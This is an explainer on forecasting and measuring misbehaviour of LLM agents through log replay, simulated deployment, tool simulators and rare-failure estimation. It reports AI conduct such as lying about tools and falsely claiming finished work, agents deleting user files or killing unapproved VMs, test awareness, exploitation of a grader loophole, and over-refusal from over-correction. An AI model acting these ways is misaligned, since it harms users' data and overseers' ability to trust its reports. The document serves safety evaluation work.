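Importance weighting also can't evaluate actions the old agent never took. If the new agent offers to send a replacement lamp and the old one never did, the log contains no result to reweight. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) points out that this problem is severe for language models, because their actions are free text and the old model would almost never have written most of what the new one writes. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes training a separate model on the logs to generate how interactions would go with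 the new agent. This removes the need for weights, but the accuracy of the estimate then depends on how realistic the generated interactions are.

### When the new agent leaves the recorded path

A shortcut is to change the agent partway through a task and assume that the rest of the old trace would still have happened. Gonuguntla measured how wrong this assumption is for coding agents, using two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, on real software bugs. After one model worked through a task, the software rebuilt the computer's state from 30% or 70% of the way through and let the other model continue from there. As a control, the original model also continued from the same point.

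The state was rebuilt by rerunning the recorded commands in a fresh container, an isolated software environment. In 707 of 708 cases, every command returned the same success or error code as before, so a faulty reconstruction is unlikely to explain the results. The table shows the share of recorded steps that the continuation repeated before it first did something different.

| Model before and after the switch | Switch early in the task | Switch late in the task |
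|---|---|---|
| Small, then large | 3% | 34% |
| Large, then small | 8% | 39% |
| Small throughout (control) | 27% | 63% |
| Large throughout (control) | 74% | 86% |

After an early switch, about three-quarters of the continuations differed from the record at the first action. The controls also drifted, even though both models ran at temperature 0, where a model should always choose its most likely next word. Gonuguntla attributes this to how the serving software runs each model, so a developer can't assume that an unchanged agent will repeat its own trace.

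The switch changed whether the bug got fixed in five cases, compared with none of the 359 controls. Gonuguntla also tested a method that predicts the result of a switch from the second model's own recorded attempt at the task. The method missed all three successes that followed a switch and predicted two that did not happen. The finding about outcomes is much less firm than the finding about the recorded steps, because it rests on only five events and on weak models that fixed at most 3% of the bugs on their own.

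A developer therefore has to run a changed agent to find out what it would do, but can use the recorded interaction as the starting point.

### How OpenAI simulates a deployment

In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation, which replays real conversations with a model it hasn't released yet. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

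1. Choose user messages at random from recent production conversations. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message, called the prefix, and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next response in an environment that resembles production.
3. Run an automated audit of the new responses to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix the instructions for a grading model, count how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs, and use those rates as the forecast.
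5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

The shop could replay the refund trace from just after the customer gave an email address. The new agent would look up the order, choose an amount and call a simulated refund tool, so no money would be paid out. The shop could then see whether the agent still chose £105.

Replay tests cases in the proportions in which they occur in real use, whereas a conventional safety test uses prompts that somebody wrote or picked because they were difficult. The team doesn't need to imagine each situation beforehand, but it still needs graders that recognise misbehaviour. For some categories, the graders rely on the model's written reasoning, so they would work less well if later models wrote less of it down.

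Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or help with violence. The other nine included inventing facts, lying about tool results and claiming to have finished work that wasn't done.

### How good the forecasts were

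The simplest forecast is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI's existing method used "challenging prompts", production prompts that had previously made a model misbehave. Deployment Simulation could be compared with this method on nine kinds of harmful content across three releases. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, Deployment Simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%).

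The challenging prompts missed six cases, three of them on extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to the challenging prompts on that topic, so they predicted no change, but real traffic did contain a few unsafe answers. The comparison is encouraging for replay, but nine of the 13 cases came from releases that the researchers analysed in retrospect. Across all 27 cases, including small changes, replay scored 20 and the challenging prompts scored 16.

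The forecasts of exact rates were roughly right on the whole. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour forecast at 10 per 100,000 responses might really occur at 15 or at 6.7. The largest errors were about ten times as big. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 included some very good ones and some very bad ones:

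| Behaviour, per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic but acts as though it had run a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, and it predicted a decrease when the behaviour actually became more common. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues say that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

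A developer could also have assumed, without running a simulation, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. Deployment Simulation was closer to the true rate than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. But assuming no change is bound to do badly in categories chosen because their rates changed, and nobody can identify those categories before the release.

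### Changes to the analysis

The researchers publicly registered their predictions for GPT-5.4 in advance, which normally prevents a team from adjusting its method to suit the results. After the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts. After seeing the real rates, they found and corrected two mistakes. One had weakened the estimates from challenging prompts, and the other was a mistyped rate of fabricated facts for GPT-5.2.

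| Forecasts for GPT-5.4 | Closer than assuming no change | Closer than challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Made before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| Revised before anyone saw the results | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| After the corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The p-value is the chance of an average advantage at least this large if the two methods were equally good. Both corrections made Deployment Simulation look worse, so there is little reason to suspect the team made them to improve its own results. Still, the only forecasts made before the release show no clear advantage over either alternative. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues say the final comparison with challenging prompts should not count as confirmation, despite its p-value.

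The data also leave out much of OpenAI's traffic. The main experiments used ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, and all traffic from the API or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the forecasts describe ChatGPT conversations much better than agents' work.

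### Whether the model notices

Replay has a clearer advantage over conventional tests in how realistic it looks to the model. As the experiments on evaluation awareness showed, a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations as real use or a test:

| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test | Reasoned about oversight or scoring |
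|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Traditional tests | 99–100% | 0.8–76% |

The model's reasoning suggests that it mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Real users' messages seldom contain these. The near-equal rates show that replayed conversations don't look like standard tests, but there may still be subtler differences that a model could learn to notice, especially once tools are involved.

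### Two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from production, or because users bring different conversations to the new model. After a release the developer can separate the two by replaying the new model's own conversations with the same model. Any difference from the real rate must then come from the environment. The total error splits into two factors:

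forecast / real rate = (forecast / same-model replay) × (same-model replay / real rate)

The first factor is the prefix error and the second is the environment error. Suppose the shop forecasts 20 wrong refunds per 100,000 tasks. After release, replaying the new agent's own conversations gives 10, and the real rate is 40. The prefix error doubled the forecast and the environment error divided it by four. Because the errors partly cancel, the forecast is off by only a factor of 2, although the environment error alone is a factor of 4.

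For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues suspect the main cause was a mismatch between the software that generated the responses and the live product's, which they have since corrected. The environment's role in these errors is good news for the method, because engineers can make an environment more faithful but can't control what users will ask.

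Prefix errors may be larger in other settings. The four models were versions of one product, released within about seven months. If the shop's new agent could book repairs, customers would start asking for them, and no prefix from the old agent's logs would contain such a request. Even with the same model in use, misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week than between successive models, so the researchers now suspect that the most recent conversations make the best prefixes.

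As in shadow running, the user never reacts to the new agent, because the replay stops after one response. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried simulating several turns, but this did not meaningfully improve their forecasts, perhaps because their graders looked for misbehaviour in single responses. A shop that wants to know whether customers get the right refund needs the rest of the conversation.

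### Replaying agents that use tools

An agent's next turn may include hundreds of tool calls. The changed agent can't safely make them on live systems, which may also have changed since the interaction was recorded.

To study this, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used about 120,000 traces of OpenAI's own employees working with Codex on GPT-5.4. They replayed these with GPT-5.5, which was then unreleased, while another language model made up the tools' replies. They gave this tool simulator four aids:

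- **The original trace.** If the new agent makes the same call as the old one, it gets the same reply, including any temporary fault that occurred at the time.
- **The code as it was at the time.** The simulator can run commands on a copy of the files and return the real output.
- **A database of past tool calls.** Calls from other conversations show what each tool's replies usually look like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned, but can't change anything.

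To measure realism, the researchers showed a model two endings of the same trace, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The model mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had no aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all four. Guessing would give about 50%. Each aid also helped on its own.

This is a large improvement, but the conditions were favourable. The traces came only from tasks for which OpenAI had a complete copy of the code, and the judge was based on GPT-5.4, the same model that simulated the tools, so it may have missed the simulator's typical mistakes. A realistic reply can also be wrong, and a judge would have no basis for flagging an incorrect but plausible price for the lamp.

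In a second check, GPT-5.4 replayed its own traces and misbehaved at rates close to those in the real interactions, roughly within the margin of error. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. The company could learn this before giving the new model to its employees.

The original trace becomes less useful as the new agent departs from it, and in Gonuguntla's experiment most agents departed immediately when the switch came early. The simulator then has to rely on the other aids. In the shop example, it could use a copy of the order database to answer almost any question about an order. But if the new agent checks the courier's tracking service, which the old one never did, the simulator can only guess where the parcel was that day.

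OpenAI has continued to use the method, and its *GPT-5.6 system card* includes forecasts from simulated deployments of both ChatGPT and internal agents. One example from the internal simulation is a case that few people writing a test suite would think of. The user had authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines, but the agent couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking and killed the processes running on them.

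### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can replay the older, public conversations in WildChat. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues regenerated the last response in 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models, then used the results to forecast the models' rates of misbehavior. These forecasts missed the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent production data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

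Replaying old conversations can reveal faults in a new model. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report that GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared about as often in the WildChat replay as in real use, even though no model did this when people originally wrote the messages. The fault came from the model, and ordinary questions were enough to trigger it.

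For agents, WildChat is a poor substitute. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. About two-thirds of WildChat conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Outside auditors also usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Hiding that reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, and accuracy fell much more for judging whether a model had concealed its uncertainty.

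Public data do make it possible to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of the conversations to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the answers. Eleven of the models also appeared in Anthropic's results from Petri, a tool that tests models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two rankings of those models were almost identical. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that everyday conversations may reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect everyday faults. They don't know which explanation is right, though the second would be less comforting.

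### Learning from extra attempts

Replay can also provide training data. When an agent gets only one attempt at each live task, it has little chance to explore. Tan and colleagues ease this limit with self-rewarded exploration, which saves a copy of the task's starting state and lets the agent try again later, when the computer is free.

The agent makes seven more attempts, each in its own copy, so the user's files aren't affected. The user never sees these attempts and can't rate them, so a frozen copy of the original model does the scoring. It reads the task, the first attempt and the user's feedback, and writes a marking scheme. It then scores each new attempt against the scheme three times and takes the middle score. Training compares the seven attempts with one another, as group training does in simulated environments.

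The scores needn't be exact. Let R be an attempt's true score, and suppose the model gives it R + b + e, where b is the same for every attempt at the task and e is an error no larger than ε in either direction. When the model picks the attempt with the highest score, b makes no difference to the choice, and

true score of the best attempt − true score of the chosen attempt ≤ 2ε

The extra attempts are worth making if they improve the best attempt by more than this loss. In a sample of 100 research tasks, the seven attempts at each task averaged 30 points out of 100, and the best of the seven averaged 60. The attempts chosen by the model's own scores averaged 50 points when the marking scheme drew on the user's feedback and 44 when it didn't.

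The first attempt stays out of the comparison because its score comes from the user, while the other attempts are scored by the model, which scores more generously. In 54 of the 100 tasks, the first attempt was clearly better than average. Mixing the two kinds of score would have made it look worse than average in 29 of those, so training would have discouraged good attempts.

Tan and colleagues tested this on their streams of AI-research and office tasks. The table gives the results for the smaller model, in points out of 100. "Gain" is the average improvement over the original agent during the stream, including the early tasks.

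| Method | Research: gain | Research: new tasks afterwards | Office: gain | Office: new tasks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0 | 21.3 | 0 | 40.2 |
| Retrieving past successes | +2.5 | 24.9 | +0.9 | 45.6 |
| Reinforcement learning from one attempt | +5.6 | 37.0 | −0.4 | 44.5 |
| Self-rewarded exploration | +10.7 | 41.2 | +4.5 | 46.8 |

Self-rewarded exploration did best in every column, but its lead depends on the number of extra attempts and on including user feedback in the marking scheme. On new research tasks, it scored 33.9 with three extra attempts and 36.5 with five, both below the 37.0 from single attempts. With seven but no user feedback, it scored 37.4. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a similar amount of computing reached 38.4, which leaves the full method an advantage of under three points. A second run of the full method, with the tasks in a different order,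 scored 40.7, so the lead is probably real.

The user in these experiments was a language model, which returned a score and a comment every time and showed no impatience. Before the researchers added a check on file formats, it gave partial credit for plain text files named as Word documents, and the agents learned to exploit this. In a separate test, the researchers made the comments misleading on 80% of tasks. After brief training, the agent scored 29.0, little better than the 28.2 it reached with no feedback. The numerical scores stayed correct in that test, so it gives little evidence about the effect of users who rate bad work highly.

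That case is the worrying one for the shop. If a customer gives the £105 refund five stars, the marking scheme may treat a generous refund as what customers want. The seven extra attempts would then be scored by the same mistaken standard, so one misleading rating would affect seven training examples instead of one. Attempts that overpay would score highest, and because the error differs between attempts, it doesn't cancel out.

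### Traces rebuilt as test environments

Deployment Simulation stops after one response, and self-rewarded exploration uses its saved copies soon after the task. A developer can also turn a trace into a permanent test that any later version of the agent can attempt from beginning to end. In *From Agent Traces to Agent Simulations*, Feyzkhanov (2026) explains how his company, Snorkel AI, builds such tests commercially. The talk describes the company's practice but reports no measured results.

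The test for the broken lamp would have the same parts as any simulated environment. Its starting state would be a snapshot of the relevant part of the order database, and the user simulator's instructions would come from the real conversation. The test would also include a worked solution, hidden from the agent. A snapshot is enough because the agent needs only a small part of the shop's data, but the snapshot should include records the old agent never opened, since a better agent might open them.

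Whoever builds the test has to fill in details missing from the log. The old agent never asked whether the kettle works, so the log doesn't include the answer. If the new agent asks, the simulated customer needs an answer, and the correct refund depends on it. An engineer could check with the real customer or look for a later complaint. Otherwise the engineer has to invent the answer, which makes the test partly fictional.

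Feyzkhanov recommends two checks before trusting the result. The verifier must pass the worked solution when it is run in place of the agent, which shows that the task is possible. It must also fail the starting state, before any action has been taken. A verifier for the lamp that checked only that the shop hadn't refunded more than £40 would pass an agent that refunded nothing. Running the agent several times afterwards shows how hard the task is.

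He also advises setting aside some tasks that nobody uses while improving the agent, and suggests starting with about 20%. Otherwise, the shop's engineers could keep adjusting the instructions until the agent passed every test they had built, yet learn little about how it would handle the next customer.

Engineers naturally build tests from the failures they remember, but those tests alone can't show whether a fix has broken ordinary work. Feyzkhanov therefore includes routine tasks alongside broken tools and database faults. For the shop, one routine task should be an order in which the lamp and the kettle both arrived broken and the right refund is £105.

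## How each approach handles rare failures

Suppose the imagined shop's agent gives a customer's home address to a stranger once in every 10 million tasks. If p is the chance of a failure on each task and the shop runs N independent tasks, then

chance of seeing at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If a failure occurs in 1 in 10 million tasks, a sample of a million tasks has only a 9.5% chance of including it, whether the tasks come from a log, a simulation or a replay. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require about 30 million tasks.

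### What a test without failures proves

The same formula shows how much a developer can conclude from a clean result. If the true rate were 3/N, a test of N tasks would show at least one failure 95% of the time. So after N tasks without a failure,

95% upper bound on p ≈ 3/N

After a million tasks without a failure, the shop can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 3 in a million, which is still 30 times the true rate in this example.

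A small trial release gives much weaker evidence. If the shop handles a million tasks a day and gives a new version to 5% of its customers for two days, the trial covers 100,000 tasks and has a 1% chance of including the disclosure. A trial with no disclosures is consistent with rates of up to 3 in 100,000, or up to 30 disclosures a day after the full release.

A test that finds no failures may not show whether a repair worked. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a small model trained to write code that compares two secret tokens safely. The model fails when it writes a plain equality test, because the time such a test takes can reveal part of the secret. In 2,000 attempts each, the versions from before and after this training typically produced no failures, so the upper bound on the failure rate was 0.15%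 for both. Confirming that the training had made failures rarer took a few hundred thousand attempts. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that ordinary sampling can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, because the result is almost always zero for both.

The bound also applies only to the mix of tasks in the test. Running 100 tasks 10,000 times each makes a million attempts, but none of them tests a situation outside those 100. Repetition helps when the situation is ordinary and the model only occasionally gets it wrong. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. When the model always chose its most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it answered 74% of them harmfully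 at least once.

### Rare failures in production

At a million tasks a day, the shop's agent will disclose an address about once every ten days, even if nobody anticipated that failure. Each disclosure adds a real example to the log but also harms a customer. If people report 2% of these disclosures and the shop waits for five reports, the exposure formula gives a delay of almost seven years.

Training on the logs is unlikely to correct the failure by itself. Suppose the shop trains on 10,000 conversations at a time and scores each one +1 or −1. Only about one batch in 1,000 will contain a disclosure, and changing that conversation's score from +1 to −1 lowers the batch's average reward by 0.0002. Ordinary variation in customers' ratings would hide a change that small. That conversation may even keep its +1, since the stranger got what they wanted.

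In July 2026, several developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases without permission, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the team behind OpenAI's coding agent Codex, wrote that the team had investigated "a handful of reports", in a post quoted by Willison (2026). Most often, the user had given the agent full access and was running it without automatic review or the sandbox that limits what it can change. The model then tried to change the setting that tells programs where the user's home folder is, to use a temporary folder instead, and deleted the real home folder by mistake.

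eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes one developer, Joey Kudish, who said the model finished his task correctly and then started a cleanup he hadn't asked for. He recovered his files from backups.

Failures like the home-folder deletion can be rare because several conditions have to coincide. As a hypothetical example, suppose 5% of tasks run without protection, the agent redefines the home folder in 1 in 1,000 of those, and it then deletes the wrong folder 1 time in 100. The failure would occur in only 1 in 2 million tasks overall, but in 1 in 100 of the tasks where the first two conditions are met.

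Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI found that it was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, though the rates were low. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) gives the rates of destructive behaviour in OpenAI's internal simulation as 0.019% for GPT-5.6 and 0.003% for GPT-5.5. A rate of 0.019% would barely affect an average test score, but at the shop's volume it would mean 190 destructive actions a day.

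### Turning one incident into a permanent test

A single incident becomes much more useful when an engineer rebuilds its trace as a permanent test, as in the broken lamp example. For the address disclosure, the verifier would fail any attempt that reveals the address. Anthropic suggests that teams measure how long it takes to turn a production incident into a permanent test.

An agent can easily pass a single test for the wrong reason, such as recognising a particular name or phrase, so the engineer can generate variants in which the stranger knows different facts, words the request differently or asks for a phone number instead. As with other rebuilt tests, the shop should keep some variants out of training.

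The shop also needs to make the variants far more common in training than the dangerous situation is in production. If they make up 1% of the training tasks, group training can compare attempts that reveal the address with attempts that don't. Training can then change the agent's behaviour even though the failure is too rare in production to affect the average reward.

OpenAI has used this approach to address data loss. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* describes user reports of an earlier model that sometimes deleted and recreated a file when it couldn't apply an edit. If something interrupted the agent between the two steps, the file was lost. OpenAI planned to train this behaviour out of future models and to limit risky sequences of edits until then.

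OpenAI later noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the task. To train GPT-5.3-Codex, it added a simulated user who made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and rewarded the agent for leaving them in place. OpenAI also created a test of how well models avoid destructive actions. Scores reprinted by OwnYourAI rose from 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex to 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

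The largest increase came with the model that received this training, which suggests the training helped, though the models probably differed in other ways too. But it didn't prevent GPT-5.6's deletions a few months later. Those mostly involved a temporary folder rather than a conflicting edit, and variants of one incident may not cover another route to the same harm.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6, received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. A particular failure that never appeared in those tasks could still occur in up to about 1 in 18,000 tasks.

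### Over-correction

An agent that trains heavily on a rare danger may become too cautious in ordinary situations that resemble it. Suppose 2,000 customers a day ask the shop's agent to confirm the delivery address on their own order. If training makes the agent refuse 2% of them, it turns away 40 legitimate customers a day, or 400 for each disclosure it prevents. The shop may accept these refusals because a disclosure can put someone in danger, but it would not detect them with a test suite made only of strangers' requests.

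The simplest protection is to pair each dangerous case with a similar one where the agent should go ahead. For example, one customer asks for the address on someone else's order, and another proves her identity and asks for the address on her own. An agent that refuses both fails half the tests. OpenAI's reward for preserving users' edits carries a similar risk, because an agent could earn it by never undoing an edit, even when the user asks it to. The company also added instructions to ask the user about conflicting edits before proceeding.

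Safeguards outside the model involve the same trade-off. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier models' safeguards did. It acknowledges that the new safeguards can inconvenience legitimate users, who can retry a blocked request with a less capable model.

In the worst case, training can reduce a measured risk by damaging the model. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried to reduce the chance that a small model would begin a reply with an offensive word. In their first runs, both their method and ordinary training against the risk made the model's replies collapse. Their penalty for changing the model's normal behaviour applied at the start of its reasoning instead of the start of its reply. After they moved the penalty and adopted a gentler form of training, the model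 answered normally.

### Creating rare conditions in a simulation

In a simulated environment, a developer can create a rare situation as often as needed. Suppose the shop's engineers know that the agent discloses addresses only when two people share an email account. If 1 task in 10,000 involves a shared account, and the agent discloses the address in 1 in 1,000 of those tasks, then it does so in 1 in 10 million tasks overall.

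The shop can run 10,000 simulated tasks with shared accounts and expect about ten disclosures. To recover the overall rate, it multiplies the failure rate in these tasks by their share of production:

overall rate = 1/10,000 × 10/10,000 = 1 in 10 million

This is stratified sampling, in which the developer tests each kind of task separately and weights the results by how common each kind is. With an ordinary mix of tasks, the shop would need 100 million tasks to expect the same number of failures (ten).

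Ten observed failures are consistent with a true average of roughly 5 to 18, so the overall rate could be between 0.5 and 1.8 in 10 million. A simulation also can't provide the share of tasks with shared accounts, but a log of a million tasks would contain about 100 of these, enough to estimate the share to within about 20%. If the simulated strangers are less persistent than real ones, the estimated failure rate will be too low.

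The calculation also assumes that the agent never discloses an address in any other situation. To check, the shop could run a million tasks without shared accounts. If it saw no failures, the upper bound on their failure rate would still be 3 in a million, 30 times the rate it had estimated for shared accounts. The shop would therefore have a fairly precise estimate only for the danger its engineers already knew about.

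Engineers can't list every possible danger. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that there may be too many possible inputs for a search to find every catastrophic behaviour.

### Searching for the dangerous tasks

Some methods search for failure-prone tasks automatically. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes one that starts with a small sample, identifies which kinds of input cause failures, draws more of those and repeats the process. It then uses importance weighting, which developers can also apply to old logs, to correct for having chosen difficult inputs. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* applies the weights to inputs instead of an agent's actions, so each failure is weighted by the task's probability in real use divided by its probability in the test.

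In the shop's test, a task with a shared account is 10,000 times as common as in production, so each failure counts as 1/10,000.

The search showed that the failure rates of models with over 99.9% accuracy could differ by a factor of up to 2.4. However, the search needs some early failures to guide it. If the test never draws tasks with shared accounts, reweighting can't account for the disclosures that happen in those tasks.

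When failures vary in severity, a developer can search for the worst ones in stages. Suppose the agent overpays 10% of refunds by at least £1, 1% by at least £10, 0.1% by at least £50 and 0.01% by at least £100. The developer runs a random sample of tasks, keeps the worst tenth, and generates similar tasks that also lead to overpayments of at least £1. They then keep the worst tenth of those and repeat the process up to £100. At each stage the developer only has to estimate a share of about 10%, and multiplying the four shares gives the rate of 1 in 10,000 for the largest overpayments. This takes far fewer tasks than estimating that rate directly.

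*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to estimate how often prompts cause extremely long or repetitive answers. The approach needed as few as 200 evaluations. It didn't require access to the model's internals, so it also worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the prompts were randomly generated sequences of words or word fragments, so Eshra and colleagues advise against reading the results as rates in real use.

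*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains that underestimating rare events can mean missing real failures, while overestimating them causes false alarms and wastes effort.

### Forecasting from near misses

An address disclosure has no obvious degrees of severity, but some requests are more likely to cause one than others. Two requests might both get a safe answer, even though one would cause a disclosure in 1 of 10 attempts and the other in 1 of a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the request's elicitation probability and use it to forecast failures that a small test hasn't shown.

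Their method first converts each request's elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of requests with a score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions log S is close to a straight line at the highest scores:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The highest score among n requests should be close to the score that one request in n exceeds, so S is 1/n. Solving the line for that score and converting it back gives

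ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

Suppose the shop tests 1,000 requests. One in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 0.1%. Extending the line through these two points gives a probability of 0.56% for the riskiest of 10,000 requests and 2.1% for the riskiest of 100,000. The shop can therefore forecast a serious risk without seeing any disclosures.

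The main experiments tested whether Claude models would reveal how to make dangerous chemical or biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, and the researchers calculated each request's probability of producing a particular harmful answer. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores were too low 72% of the time.

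If a forecast of 2% is accurate only to within a factor of ten, the true probability could be anywhere from 0.2% to 20%. The total risk is also higher than that of the riskiest single request, because small risks add up. If 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disclosure, the chance of at least one disclosure is 63%.

Jones and colleagues also forecast whether Claude would choose power-seeking and similar actions in multiple-choice questions under different standing instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. They note that a model's answers to these questions might not reflect how it would act in more open situations. In all their experiments, the larger set was at most 1,000 times the size of the test and contained the same kinds of request.

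### Estimating each probability with fewer attempts

Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one fixed answer because sampling many answers to every request took a lot of compute. That probability doesn't include other wordings of the same harmful instructions. Angell and colleagues developed a way to estimate, with less compute, the probability of any answer that another model would judge harmful.

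To estimate how often a model gives harmful answers, researchers can make a deliberately unsafe version by adjusting the model's internal activity while it writes. They collect the unsafe version's answers and weight each one by how likely the original model is to produce it, compared with the unsafe version. Suppose the unsafe version gives 50 harmful answers in 500 attempts, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to produce each of them. The estimated rate for the original model is then 50/500 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, sampling the original model 500 times would have about a 5% chance of producing any harmful answers.

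As with old logs, very large weights would make the estimate unreliable, so the unsafe version must stay reasonably close to the original. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models' predictions, or have the unsafe version write the beginning of an answer and the original write the rest. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Harmless-looking changes in wording can greatly increase the risk of a harmful answer. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% when another model reworded the request. A developer who tests only one phrasing of each dangerous request could therefore badly underestimate the risk.

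Angell and colleagues combined these estimates with extreme value theory and used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the worst risks in the other 70%. They got good results, but the test was fairly easy because they split the requests at random, so both groups contained versions of the same original questions.

The experiments covered only single answers from small models that don't reason before answering. For an agent, the developer would also have to simulate the user's replies. The importance weights would multiply across turns, which is the same problem that makes reweighting old logs unreliable for long tasks.

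Reichherzer and colleagues get their unsafe version by reversing the model's safety training. Their method, ALE, compares the model's predictions before and after that training and pushes them in the opposite direction:

log p_α = log p_before + α × (log p_before − log p_after) − a correction that makes the probabilities add up to 1

Setting α to −1 gives the trained model and 0 gives the original. Higher values make the suppressed failure more common. In the example with secret tokens, 124 of 1,024 attempts (12%) failed at α = 4.5. The probabilities of those failing answers also show how quickly the failure rate changes with α, so the developer can extrapolate back to the trained model. If s is the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate,

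rate at α = −1 ≈ 12% × exp(−5.5s)

A slope of 1.6, for example, would give about 2 in 100,000. Pernice and Aranguri had used a similar extrapolation to estimate rare harmful behaviours with 30 times fewer attempts than ordinary sampling. ALE needs to label only one batch of attempts, because it gets the slope from the failures in that batch.

ALE's estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements in 37 of 41 cases. With about 1,000 labelled attempts, it could estimate rates as low as about 1 in 100,000. Reweighting worked better for short pieces of code with one kind of failure. For longer code, the unsafe version didn't always reproduce every kind of failure, and extrapolation avoided some large errors. Both approaches depend on the exaggerated failures resembling the real ones. Reversing safety training may reveal little about a mistake the training never addressed.

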